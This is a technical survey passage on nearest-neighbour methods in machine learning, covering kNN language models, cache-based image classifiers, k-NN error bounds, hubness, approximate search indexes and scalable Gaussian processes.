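A hybrid classifier can average the class probabilities from a neighbour vote with those from the softmax. The best-known system of this kind is the nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), and similar methods exist for images. In language models, adding the vote usually improves next-token prediction on average, but it has done little for question answering.

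### How a nearest-neighbour language model works

In next-token prediction, each token in the vocabulary is a class. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a memory bank by running a trained language model once over a collection of text. Each position in the text gives one entry, so a text of 103 million tokens gives 103 million entries. The key is the feature vector that the model computes from the preceding tokens, and the value, which serves as the label, is the token that came next.

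To predict the token after a new context $x$, the system computes the context's feature vector and finds the $k$ nearest keys, with $k = 1{,}024$ in the original experiments. It then holds a softmax vote with a temperature of 1: a neighbour at squared Euclidean distance $d_i$ gets the weight $e^{-d_i}$, and a token's probability $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is its share of the total weight. The last step mixes the result with the language model's own softmax output:

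$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}} .$$

For example, suppose the context is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The search returns three neighbours: "Canberra" at distance 1, "Canberra" at distance 2 and "Sydney" at distance 2.

| Token | Softmax output | Neighbour vote | Mixture, $\lambda = 0.25$ | Mixture, $\lambda = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
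| Sydney | 55.0% | 21.2% | 46.5% | 33.0% |
| Canberra | 30.0% | 78.8% | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Melbourne | 15.0% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

The top token changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra" when $\lambda$ passes 0.30. In general, if the softmax probabilities of two tokens differ by $m$, the vote can reverse their order only if $m < \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, because the vote's margin can't exceed 1. With $\lambda = 0.25$ the limit is 33 percentage points, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 11. A small $\lambda$ therefore leaves most of the confident predictions unchanged.

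### The first results

The usual measure of a language model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that it gives to the true next token. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 16 tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 16. Lower is better. Khandelwal and colleagues reported these results:

| Model's training text | Text in the memory bank | Test text | Softmax alone | Mixture |
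|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | The same | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | The same | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The WikiText-103 result was a record at the time. In the third row, the mixture beat the same network trained on all three billion tokens, which had a perplexity of 15.17. But that network had only 247 million parameters, so it may have been too small to make full use of that much text. In the last row, the memory bank improved the Wikipedia model's predictions on books, but the model trained on books still did much better.

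Khandelwal and colleagues looked at the cases where the vote helped most and found that many involved names, facts or near-copies of training sentences. In one case, a passage about an early New Zealand rugby team ended with "significant impact on the". The softmax output gave the true next word, "development", a probability of 12%, while the vote gave it 99.8% because the training text contained a very similar sentence about the same team.

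### Which explanations survived testing

The WikiText-103 result is puzzling because the memory bank held only text the model had already trained on. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) reduced the base model's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17 by adding the vote. They then tried to reproduce the gain by other means.

Xu and colleagues' best-supported explanation for why neighbour votes help is that the vote uses a different feature vector from the softmax layer. The softmax layer uses the output of the network's last block, while the keys come from just before that block's feed-forward layer. Xu and colleagues trained a second softmax layer on the earlier vector and mixed its output with the first layer's, without any memory bank. Perplexity fell to 20.35, a drop just over half as large as the one from adding neighbour votes.

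A second factor is approximate search, which sometimes misses true neighbours and gets distances wrong, but exact search gave a worse perplexity of 19.74. Xu and colleagues suspect that the errors reduce overfitting to the training text. The third factor is the temperature, which improved perplexity by up to 3.7% in some settings, though it is more a condition for good results than an explanation of them.

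The other explanations failed:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vote memorises the training text | Mix in a network trained to overfit that text | No gain |
| The vote is just a second model | Combine two base models, then add the vote | The vote still helps |
| The vote removes unlikely tokens | Keep only the top softmax tokens and mix them back in | No gain |
| The vote uses a different distance | Search with the softmax layer's inner product | The same gain |
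| The softmax layer can never rank some tokens first | Check the layer's weight vectors | No such tokens |
| The vote acts like softer training labels | Train a new model on the base model's probabilities | No gain |
| The softmax layer has too few vectors per token | Train up to nine vectors for each token | No consistent gain beyond the first |

The memory bank held about 5,000 vectors for each token in the vocabulary, and perplexity improved almost in proportion to how much of the bank Xu and colleagues kept. The bank therefore seems to provide a benefit of its own, which none of the trained replacements reproduced.

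### Does the vote help with rare words?

Khandelwal and colleagues suggested that explicit memory is particularly useful for rare patterns. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*. The mixture raises a token's probability only if $p_{\text{kNN}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{LM}}$. On average, this was true only of tokens that appeared about 100,000 times or more in the memory bank. "Song", with 67,141 appearances, was near this threshold and still gained, because the vote gave it 53% and the softmax output gave it 42%. "Intoxicated", with five appearances, got 14% from the vote and 52% from the softmax output.

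The search often misses rare tokens. Even with 1,024 neighbours, tokens with fewer than ten entries were missing from the results more than half the time. Their entries are scattered among those of other tokens, and the compression that makes the bank searchable distorts them more than those of common tokens. These results compare average probabilities, but perplexity depends on logarithms, so a few large gains on rare tokens could still lower it.

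Rare words can also make a sentence's grammar harder to judge, and the vote does help with this. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) tested whether models give a grammatical sentence more probability than an ungrammatical variant. For relative clauses, the vote raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41% to 70% with rare words and from 89% to 95% with common ones. Liu and Kim chose their main settings partly because they helped with rare words, so the gains are probably somewhat overestimated. Their result is compatible with that of Nishida and colleagues, because a neighbour with the same sentence structure can help to predict a verb's ending even if the rare noun before it is missing from the bank.

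### Good memory, poor reasoning

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* whether lower perplexity leads to better answers. They used Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models with seven or eight billion parameters. One memory bank held 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each bank lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other.

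They first tried nine tasks that a memory of similar text might help solve, such as judging whether a review is positive or identifying the topic of a news story. They report gains on eight, but they count the better result from the two banks. With the Wikipedia bank alone, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 71.8% for Llama-2 and stayed at about 73.4% for Llama-3. Later tests on the same tasks were just as mixed. *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 0.6 points for Mistral, and *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 0.2 points for GPT-2. The evidence that the vote helps even on easy tasks is therefore weak.

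On tasks that need more reasoning, the vote usually did slight harm. The table shows scores with the Wikipedia bank.

| Task | Llama-2 | Llama-2 with vote | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 23.2 | 22.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.8 | 38.3 | 44.9 | 43.9 |
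| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.0 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 45.7 | 44.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 30.7 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 39.0 |

The score fell in 17 of 18 cases across six knowledge tasks and three models, and the average loss over all 18 was 0.7 points. Most of the losses are too small to mean much on their own.

The neighbours that cause errors match the wording of the question without answering it. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, a model answered "Tesco" alone but "Asda" with the vote, because the bank contained the phrase "supermarket giant Asda". Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours supplied actors from the first series only, and the vote made a correct answer wrong.

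Geng and colleagues then added the test questions and their answers to the bank, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama-3's score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 on OpenBookQA, which is multiple choice. It rose only to 46.4 on Natural Questions and 49.9 on HotpotQA, although perplexity on both fell from over 100 to below 10.

They conclude that reasoning remains limited even with perfect retrieval. The size of $\lambda$ may be part of the reason. If they kept it at 0.3 or less, as in their main tests, the vote could not overturn a wrong token that led the correct one by more than 43 percentage points. A larger $\lambda$ would not have helped with ordinary retrieval, though. When they tuned $\lambda$ directly on examples from OpenBookQA and HotpotQA, the best value was close to zero.

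### Why lower perplexity need not give better answers

A few large improvements can lower perplexity even if the vote makes many other predictions slightly worse. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the vote can at worst multiply the true token's probability by 0.75, which adds 0.29 to its negative log. If the vote instead raises the true token's probability from 0.1% to 25%, the negative log falls by 5.5, which outweighs 19 of those worst cases.

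An answer, however, depends on which token has the highest probability. The token that rose to 25% still ranks below a wrong one at 60%, so this large improvement in perplexity doesn't change the output. Small drops in probability elsewhere can push a correct token from first place to second. Nishida and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which the vote made predictions worse for most tokens, even though perplexity improved.

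Perplexity tests also supply the correct preceding text at every step, whereas a model writing an answer has to continue from its own mistakes. In another example from Geng and colleagues, the correct answer was the B-17 bomber, but after "B-" the neighbour vote favoured "25", and the model went on to name the B-25 Mitchell.

### Do stronger models still benefit?

The gain in perplexity tends to shrink as the base model improves. Xu and colleagues saw it fall from 3.4 points for an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to 0.8 for one with 774 million. The table shows a similar trend on WikiText-103.

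| Study | Model | Softmax alone | Mixture | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 37% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 21% |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 10.63 | 9.74 | 8% |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 9.70 | 9.32 | 4% |

Model strength may not be the only cause, because GPT-2's developers left Wikipedia out of its training data. The memory bank therefore gave GPT-2 new text, whereas the Llama models had probably seen much of it. Cao and colleagues found that, for every size of GPT-2, further training on the same text lowered perplexity more than the vote did. But that training lowered the average score on the nine simple tasks from 67.5% to 60.8%, while the vote left it almost unchanged.

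Wei and colleagues (2025) found that the vote raised the average score on five question-answering benchmarks from 32.8 to 33.2 for Llama-2 and from 32.1 to 32.6 for Mistral. Searching a token-level memory makes each prediction much slower.

Recent work therefore replaces the search with a second network trained to imitate $p_{\text{kNN}}$. The training loss combines the network's divergence from $p_{\text{kNN}}$ with the ordinary next-token prediction loss, and the system mixes the network's output with the base model's as before. In the same question-answering test, such a network raised the averages to 35.4 and 36.1, well above those with the real vote. The network may do better because it gives some probability even to tokens that the search misses, which get zero from the vote.

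In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) built networks of this kind for biology, law and finance and attached them to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The average score rose by 9 to 10 points at every size. Most of the gain came from biology, where the added network had trained on the same kind of instructions as the benchmark's. An identical network trained only on next-token prediction helped less. It raised the biology score of the smaller of two test models from 5.4 to 13.0, while the network trained to imitate neighbour votes raised it to 23.2. So learning from neighbours still helps these models, but the resulting system no longer has a memory bank that people can inspect or edit.

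### Cache models for images

Image classifiers can use a small memory bank, often called a cache, in much the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, added one to CLIP, which can classify images without any labelled examples by comparing an image's feature vector $z$ with a vector $w_c$ computed from the name of each class. Tip-Adapter stores the vectors $z_i$ of a few labelled images per class and adds their similarities to CLIP's score:

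$$s_c = w_c \cdot z + \alpha \sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = c]\, e^{-\beta(1 - z\cdot z_i)} .$$

All the vectors have length one, so each stored image has the weight it would have in softmax voting, with $\beta = 1/\tau$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the whole cache.

Unlike the votes in a kNN-LM, the cache's contributions don't have to sum to one, so they are small when nothing in the cache resembles the query. With $\beta = 5$, for example, sixteen images at a cosine similarity of 0.9 add $9.7\alpha$ to their class's score, but at 0.5 they add only $1.3\alpha$.

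With 16 labelled images per class, Zhang and colleagues obtained these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP with class names only | 60.3% |
| Linear probe on CLIP features | 56.1% |
| Tip-Adapter, no training | 62.0% |
| Tip-Adapter, stored vectors fine-tuned | 65.5% |

The linear probe discards what CLIP learned about the class names and has too few images to make up for it, whereas Tip-Adapter uses both that information and the images. Fine-tuning took only five minutes and gave most of the gain. But it trains the stored vectors as weights, so they are no longer the feature vectors of actual images, and predictions are harder to trace to examples.

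### Choosing the mixing weight

The simplest choice is one fixed $\lambda$, tuned on held-out text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the model had trained on the same kind of text, and 0.65 when the kind of text was new. The best value also rose with the size of the memory bank. Zhang and colleagues use a larger $\alpha$ when the new images differ more from CLIP's training data. The best weight also depends on how much the vote adds to the softmax output. Xu and colleagues found that it was 0.27 with keys from the earlier layer and 0.07 with keys from the softmax layer's input vector.

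A fixed weight gives the neighbour vote the same influence on tokens it helps and tokens it harms. Xu and colleagues calculated that choosing the better of the two predictions for every token would reduce perplexity to 14.23, compared with 19.17 for a fixed $\lambda$. That choice requires knowing the true token, so no real system can make it, but the gap suggests a variable weight could help.

Neighbour distance is an obvious guide, since a fixed $\lambda$ ignores how far away the neighbours are. Adding 3 to every distance in the Australian example leaves $p_{\text{kNN}}$ exactly the same, because every token keeps its share of the total weight. A simple alternative is to let the total weight set $\lambda$:

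$$\lambda(x) = \frac{W}{W + c}, \qquad W = \sum_i e^{-d_i},$$

where $c$ is a constant to tune. With $c = 1$, the original distances give $\lambda = 0.39$ and the answer "Canberra". With the larger distances, $\lambda$ falls to 0.03 and the answer is "Sydney", as in the softmax output alone.

Researchers have also trained small networks to choose $k$ or $\lambda$ for each token, mainly for machine translation. Nishida and colleagues point out that these methods don't directly address the harm to rare tokens. Rules based on distance can also fail. The "supermarket giant" that led to "Asda" closely matched the question, so such a rule would have given it weight.

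## How accuracy, memory and search time change with the stored data

A neighbour vote usually becomes more accurate as the memory bank grows, because each query finds closer neighbours. The improvement slows as examples accumulate, but storage and exact search time keep growing in proportion to the size of the bank. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to twice as many examples takes about eight times as long.

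### How fast the error falls

Stone's theorem guarantees that a k-NN vote eventually reaches the Bayes error, but it gives no rate. Rimanic and colleagues prove a bound on the rate that takes the extractor $f$ into account. They consider two classes, with $\eta(x)$ again the probability that input $x$ has label 1. Take any function $g$ that predicts this probability from the feature vector, such as a linear head, and let

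$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(f(X)) - \eta(X))^2\big]$$

be its mean squared error. Suppose also that $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that its predictions for two feature vectors differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. With $n$ stored examples and $d$ features, the vote's expected error then exceeds the Bayes error of the original inputs by at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right) + O\!\left(L\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/d}\right) + O\!\left(S^{1/4}\right).$$

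Each $O$ hides a constant, so the bound shows how the terms shrink rather than what the error will be.

The term $1/\sqrt{k}$ comes from the randomness of individual labels. If both labels are equally likely around a query, the share of one label typically differs from one half by 0.16 among 10 neighbours and by 0.05 among 100.

The term $L(k/n)^{1/d}$ comes from the distance to the neighbours. If $n$ points fill a cube of side 1 evenly, a smaller cube that holds $k$ of them has volume $k/n$ and so has side $(k/n)^{1/d}$. Over that distance, the probability being predicted can change by up to about $L(k/n)^{1/d}$, so the neighbours' labels may have different odds from the query's.

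The term $S^{1/4}$ comes from using the extractor, and storing more data does not reduce it. Part of it covers lost information, which raises the Bayes error by at most $2\sqrt{S}$. The rest arises because $\eta$ need not vary smoothly over the feature space. It only has to be close to the smooth function $g$ for most inputs, and the fourth root comes from balancing how close it is against the fraction of inputs for which this holds. The fourth root makes the term large even for good features, so a squared error of 0.0001 still contributes 0.1. Rimanic and colleagues note that a more careful proof could improve the exponent.

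The corresponding bound for raw inputs has no third term, but $d$ becomes the number of raw values. With unlimited data, an extractor could therefore only reduce accuracy, so its benefit comes entirely from making better use of limited data.

Adding neighbours shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, the distance term. If $L$ and the hidden constants are all 1, the two terms are equal at $k = n^{2/(d+2)}$. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images and ten features, that gives $k \approx 10$, and both terms are about 0.31. With 1,024 features and the same $k$, the distance term is 0.99, which makes the bound practically useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. More data would not fix this, because halving the distance term at a fixed $k$ takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is about a thousand times as many for ten features and an impossible number for 1,024.

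### Why a vote can need better features than a linear head

Two feature extractors can support equally accurate linear heads but give nearest-neighbour votes of different accuracy. For example, one feature might separate two classes, with values near 1 for A and near −1 for B, while many other features contain only noise. If the useful feature is shrunk to a tenth of its size, a linear head can multiply that feature's weight by ten and give the same probabilities as before. But the feature's contribution to the squared distance between the classes drops from about 4 to about 0.04, while the noise contributes as much as before. The nearest neighbours will then often come from the wrong class.

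The bound reflects this through $L$. For a two-class linear head with weight vector $w$, one can take $L = \lVert w\rVert/4$, so the rescaled features have the same $S$ but a larger $L$. If two extractors have similar values of $S$, the one whose head needs smaller weights should suit a vote better. This comparison only works for features on a similar overall scale, because the bound's hidden constant depends on the size of the region the features occupy. Multiplying *every* feature by ten would divide the weights by ten without changing any neighbours.

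Rimanic and colleagues tested these ideas with 30 feature transformations, including principal component analysis, NCA and many pretrained networks. They used three image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and three sets of reviews (IMDB, SST2 and Yelp). For each transformation they measured the error of a 1-NN rule and trained a softmax layer. They couldn't compute $S$ because the true class probabilities are unknown, so they used the layer's squared error against the actual test labels. On average this differs from $S$ by the same amount for every transformation, so they could still use it to rank them.

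The number of features predicted the 1-NN error poorly, and on the text datasets the correlation was very weak or negative. Transformations with the same number of features could have very different errors. On images, the squared error predicted the 1-NN error well, and adding the size of the weights hardly helped. On text, the squared error alone was a poor predictor for some of the best transformations. Among transformations with similar squared errors, smaller weights were associated with a lower 1-NN error, which is consistent with the bound. On SST2, the correlation using both measures was 0.92 for one neighbour and up to 0.97 for eight.

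The correlation was bound to improve somewhat, because the method for combining the two measures picks the mix that correlates best with the error. The correct ordering of the best text transformations is stronger evidence. The experiments also go beyond the theorem, which covers two classes, because four of the six datasets have more than two.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, turned the 1-NN rule into a test of whether a target accuracy is realistic. For $C$ classes and a 1-NN error of $R_1$, they estimate the Bayes error as

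$$\hat R = \frac{R_1}{1 + \sqrt{1 - \frac{C R_1}{C-1}}} .$$

With two classes and a 1-NN error of 18%, the formula estimates a Bayes error of 10%, which is correct for the first section's example of labels that ignore position. The system repeats the calculation for many pretrained extractors and keeps the lowest estimate, because each extractor adds its own bias. Correcting a label doesn't change any distances, so the system can update its estimate in 0.2 milliseconds with 50,000 stored and 10,000 test examples. The estimate can be too high because a small bank inflates the 1-NN error, or too low because the formula gives only a lower bound on the Bayes error.

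### Intrinsic dimension

Votes on 1,024 features work far better than the bound suggests, probably because real feature vectors don't fill all 1,024 dimensions. For example, photographs of one object rotating on a turntable lie on a closed curve in feature space, however many features describe each photograph. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a typical point.

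A common estimator, TwoNN, uses each point's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its two nearest neighbours. In $m$ dimensions the second neighbour is more than $t$ times as far away as the first with probability $t^{-m}$, which leads to

$$m \approx \frac{1}{\text{average of } \ln(r_2/r_1)} .$$

In *ANN Search*, Dimitropoulos (2026) applied TwoNN to 640-number embeddings of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and estimated an intrinsic dimension of 17.85. This means the second neighbour was typically about 6% farther away than the first. Other features give estimates of the same order. *SeeSE3* (2026) reports 9.2 for DINOv2, 10.8 for DINOv3 and 9.6 for CLIP, but on indoor scenes, where most of the variation should come from the six dimensions of camera position and direction. In *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025), three estimators all gave values far below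 1,024 for several networks that turn chest X-rays into 1,024 features.

Replacing $d$ with 17.85 in the distance term gives 0.52 for ten neighbours on ImageNet, compared with 0.99 for the nominal dimension. This argument is rough because the theorem uses the number of features. The estimates are also uncertain. *Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) points out that TwoNN gives higher values for larger samples, so a figure from 1.28 million images is not directly comparable with one from a few thousand. Even with 17.85 dimensions, halving the distance to the neighbours would require about 240,000 times as much data.

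### Hubs

High dimension also makes distances between points more alike. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with random points whose coordinates follow a normal distribution. The distances vary widely in three dimensions, but in 300 dimensions most are around 25 and none of the 10,000 distances is below 20. A little noise is then enough to change which point is nearest.

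A point slightly closer than most to the centre of the data is also slightly closer to nearly every other point. Such a point, called a hub, becomes a neighbour of a great many others and so has a disproportionate influence on the results. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that this influence becomes more unequal as dimension rises, and notes that hubs can turn up in the results of unrelated queries.

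*GICDM* (2026) measured hubness on real features by listing the five nearest neighbours of every point. On ImageNet with DINOv2 features, the top 1% of points appeared in these lists more than four times as often as average, and 10% of points never appeared. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of points would never appear. DINOv2 was the least affected of the four image encoders compared.

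A hub with a wrong label is especially harmful to a classifier because it votes on so many queries. The pruning by Geirhos and colleagues, which reduces the weight of images that often contribute to errors, should catch many of these hubs. A point that is never among the five nearest neighbours of any query takes up storage without affecting any decision, although it may vote if $k$ is larger than five.

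### What a larger bank adds

Geirhos and colleagues found that error on ImageNet falls steadily as the bank grows, for every encoder they tried. With only one stored image per class, the error is 41% using DINOv2 ViT-L/14, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

A small encoder with a large bank can be as accurate as a large encoder with a small bank. Three sizes of DINOv2 reached roughly 79% accuracy with banks of very different sizes. The table also lists the storage each combination needs at four bytes per number.

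| Encoder | Weights | Stored images | Size of encoder | Size of bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 21 million | 1.28 million | 0.1 GB | 2.0 GB | 2.1 GB |
| ViT-B/14 | 86 million | about 150,000 | 0.3 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.8 GB |
| ViT-L/14 | 300 million | about 70,000 | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB | 1.5 GB |

The medium-sized encoder needs the least total storage. The small one needs the least computation, because it processes each query with about a fourteenth as many weights as the large one.

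For banks of up to a billion images, Geirhos and colleagues used the JFT photographs with machine-generated labels. They fitted a curve to the results for each encoder. For ViT-L/14 it is

$$\text{error in per cent} \approx \frac{118}{(\log_{10} n)^{0.94}},$$

so the error is almost inversely proportional to the logarithm of the bank's size. The fitted curves give these errors:

| Stored images | ViT-S/14 | ViT-L/14 |
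|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 42% |
| 1 million | 29% | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 15% |

The first thousandfold increase in stored data nearly halves the large encoder's error, while the second removes only a third of it. Extending the curve slightly beyond the measured range suggests that the nearest-neighbour vote would need about six billion images to match the 13.7% error of the linear probe, which learned from 1.28 million.

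The choice of images matters as much as their number. With ImageNet's own training images and labels, the vote reaches an error of 16.5% using 1.28 million examples, while with JFT it needs roughly 100 million. ImageNet's training photographs come from the same collection process as its test photographs, and people checked their labels, whereas the JFT labels contain the mistakes of another classifier. A bank of a million well-matched examples may therefore be more useful than one of tens of millions of loosely related ones. The exception is a system that must classify many kinds of image, since the larger bank did better on drawings and other renditions.

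### Storage and exact search

A bank of 1.28 million vectors, each with 1,024 four-byte numbers, takes 5.2 GB. A linear head for 1,000 classes on the same features takes 4.1 MB. The bank is 1,280 times larger because it keeps one vector for each image, and there are 1,280 stored images per class, while the head keeps one vector for each class.

| What the system stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Linear head or one prototype per class, 1,000 classes | 4.1 MB |
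| Bank of 1.28 million vectors | 5.2 GB |
| Bank of 103 million vectors, as in the first kNN-LM | 422 GB |
| Bank of a billion vectors | 4.1 TB |
| Full kernel matrix for 1.28 million examples | 6.6 TB |

An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. For the ImageNet bank this takes 1.3 billion multiplications, against one million for the linear head. The search adds less than 2% to the arithmetic, because ViT-L/14 needs around 80 billion multiplications to turn a photograph into a feature vector, since nearly all of its 300 million weights act on each of 257 tokens. The processor also has to read the whole 5.2 GB bank, although a batch of queries can share each read. For much larger banks, Geirhos and colleagues used the approximate search program ScaNN.

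In language models, by contrast, exact search can take far more computation than the network. A network with 247 million weights needs about that many multiplications per token, whereas an exact search through 103 million keys of 1,024 numbers each needs 105 billion, about 400 times as many. The system has to repeat this search for every token, so a nearest-neighbour language model is hardly usable without approximate search.

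### Ways to avoid comparing everything

Approximate search is faster than exact search but is not guaranteed to find the true neighbours. The usual measure of its quality is recall, the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbours that it returns.

**Hashing** sorts the stored vectors into buckets so that close vectors tend to share one. A simple version draws random planes through the origin and puts two vectors in the same bucket if they lie on the same side of every plane. Two vectors at an angle of $\theta$ degrees fall on the same side of one plane with probability $1 - \theta/180$. With 16 planes, vectors 20 degrees apart share a bucket 15% of the time, and vectors 60 degrees apart 0.15% of the time. Using 20 independent sets of planes raises the chance of at least one shared bucket to 96% for the close pair and 3% for the distant one. The system then computes exact distances only for the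 vectors that share a bucket with the query.

Search trees split the space repeatedly, for example by a plane halfway between two random stored points, and use these splits to narrow the search to a small group of stored points. They work poorly in high dimensions because most points lie near some boundary, so a query's true neighbours are often on the other side.

**Graph indexes** link each stored vector to some of its neighbours. A search starts at one vector, moves to whichever linked vector is closest to the query, and continues until no link leads closer. The most widely used version, HNSW, adds sparse upper layers with long links, so the search can cross the space in a few steps before refining its position in the full bottom layer. The search also keeps a list of promising candidates so that it is less likely to stop at a vector that is closer to the query than its neighbours but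 isn't the closest overall. A longer list raises recall but slows the search. The links need storage on top of the vectors, and building the graph takes a long time.

**Quantisation** reduces the memory each vector takes. Product quantisation cuts each vector into pieces and replaces every piece with the index of the most similar entry in a learned list. Cutting a vector of 1,024 numbers into 64 pieces, with 256 possible entries for each, shrinks it from 4,096 bytes to 64 and the ImageNet bank from 5.2 GB to 82 MB, not counting the lists. The search looks up precomputed distances for the pieces and adds them. A newer method, RaBitQ, rotates the vectors at random and keeps one bit per number, which would reduce the same bank to about 164 MB. The error bound on its estimated distances shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Systems often also group the vectors into clusters and search only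 the clusters nearest to the query.

Dimitropoulos compared five programs on a desktop computer, searching for 100 neighbours in the ImageNet embeddings. The comparison used recall and a distance score, which is one divided by the average ratio of the returned neighbours' distances to the true neighbours' distances. A score of 0.95 means that the returned neighbours are about 5% farther away than the true ones.

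| Program | Type | Reached a recall of 0.95 | Reached a distance score of 0.95 | Speed gain from the distance target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNSW | Graph | Yes | Yes | 10.0 times |
| RaBitQ | Quantisation | Yes | Yes | 8.2 times |
| SymphonyQG | Graph and quantisation | Yes | Yes | 8.5 times |
| SuCo | Related to hashing | No | Yes | – |
| Annoy | Trees | No | No | – |

On another collection, of a million image descriptors with 960 numbers each, HNSW answered 5,338 queries per second at a distance score of 0.95 but never reached a recall of 0.95. These failures depend on the settings, because the longest candidate list tested had 256 entries, which is short for finding 100 neighbours. A longer list would have raised recall but slowed the search.

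High distance scores are easy to get in high dimensions. In the 300-dimensional example above, even randomly chosen points would score about 0.8, because hardly any points are more than 25% farther from the query than its nearest neighbour. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't by itself show that the search found relevant examples.

### What missed neighbours do to the label

A classifier can tolerate missing some of the nearest neighbours if the ones found instead have the right label. To measure how many, Dimitropoulos took the 100 nearest training images for each test image in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and replaced up to 60 of them with the next-nearest ones. The share of neighbours with the right label barely changed as recall, the fraction of the true 100 nearest that remained, fell from 1.0 to 0.4.

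This test is easier than a real search. The replacements were the images ranked 101 to 160, so it mainly shows that these have the right label about as often as the first hundred. For CIFAR-10, the share of neighbours with the right label also had little room to fall, because Dimitropoulos compared raw pixels and the share was only 23% even with an exact search. The results also don't include the accuracy of the vote.

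The ImageNet votes described earlier give some support for the same conclusion with learned features. If a search for ten neighbours randomly misses each true neighbour with 60% probability, it returns ten of roughly the closest 25. A plain vote with DINOv2 features loses only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy when $k$ rises from 10 to 30, so neighbours from that range are still good evidence, and random misses should reduce accuracy only slightly.

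In real searches, misses can be concentrated in particular queries or classes. An average recall of 0.9 can mean that every query loses one neighbour in ten, which rarely changes a vote, or that one query in ten loses all its neighbours, which could change up to a tenth of the labels. Anyone deploying a nearest-neighbour vote should therefore check recall on the worst queries as well as the average. Small classes are also at risk, because if the bank contains only five examples of a class and the search misses three, the replacements will come from other classes. This happened to rare words in the language-model experiments, but approximate search slightly improved perplexity there, so exact neighbours aren't always the best for prediction.

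### Making Gaussian processes affordable

The time needed to fit an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of examples, so exact fitting soon becomes impractical. If fitting 10,000 examples took one second, fitting 1.28 million would take 24 days, and storing the kernel matrix would be a further problem.

Inducing points replace the training examples with a much smaller set of $M$ representative points $U$. The process then has to learn the function's values only at these points and interpolates between them:

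$$f(x) \approx K(x,U)\,K(U,U)^{-1} f(U).$$

Fitting with $M$ inducing points takes time proportional to $nM^2$ instead of $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 1,000 inducing points and 1.28 million examples, $nM^2$ is smaller than $n^3$ by a factor of 1.6 million. The kernel matrix of the inducing points takes only 4 MB, and training on small batches avoids storing the similarities between all the examples and the inducing points. However, the fitted function can't capture detail finer than the spacing of the inducing points. This often matters little on trained features, because each class forms a compact group.

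*SIKA-GP* (Zhao, Tuo and Tian, 2026) uses many inducing points with very little computation per query. It gives each feature its own one-dimensional Gaussian process and adds up the results. It places the inducing points on a fixed grid and uses a Laplace kernel, for which the interpolation formula can be rewritten as a sum of small bumps at successively finer scales. At each scale, only the bump that covers the query's position contributes, so the number of terms per feature grows with the logarithm of the number of inducing points, $M$. A grid of 129 points needs nine terms per feature, and a grid of 1,025 points needs twelve.

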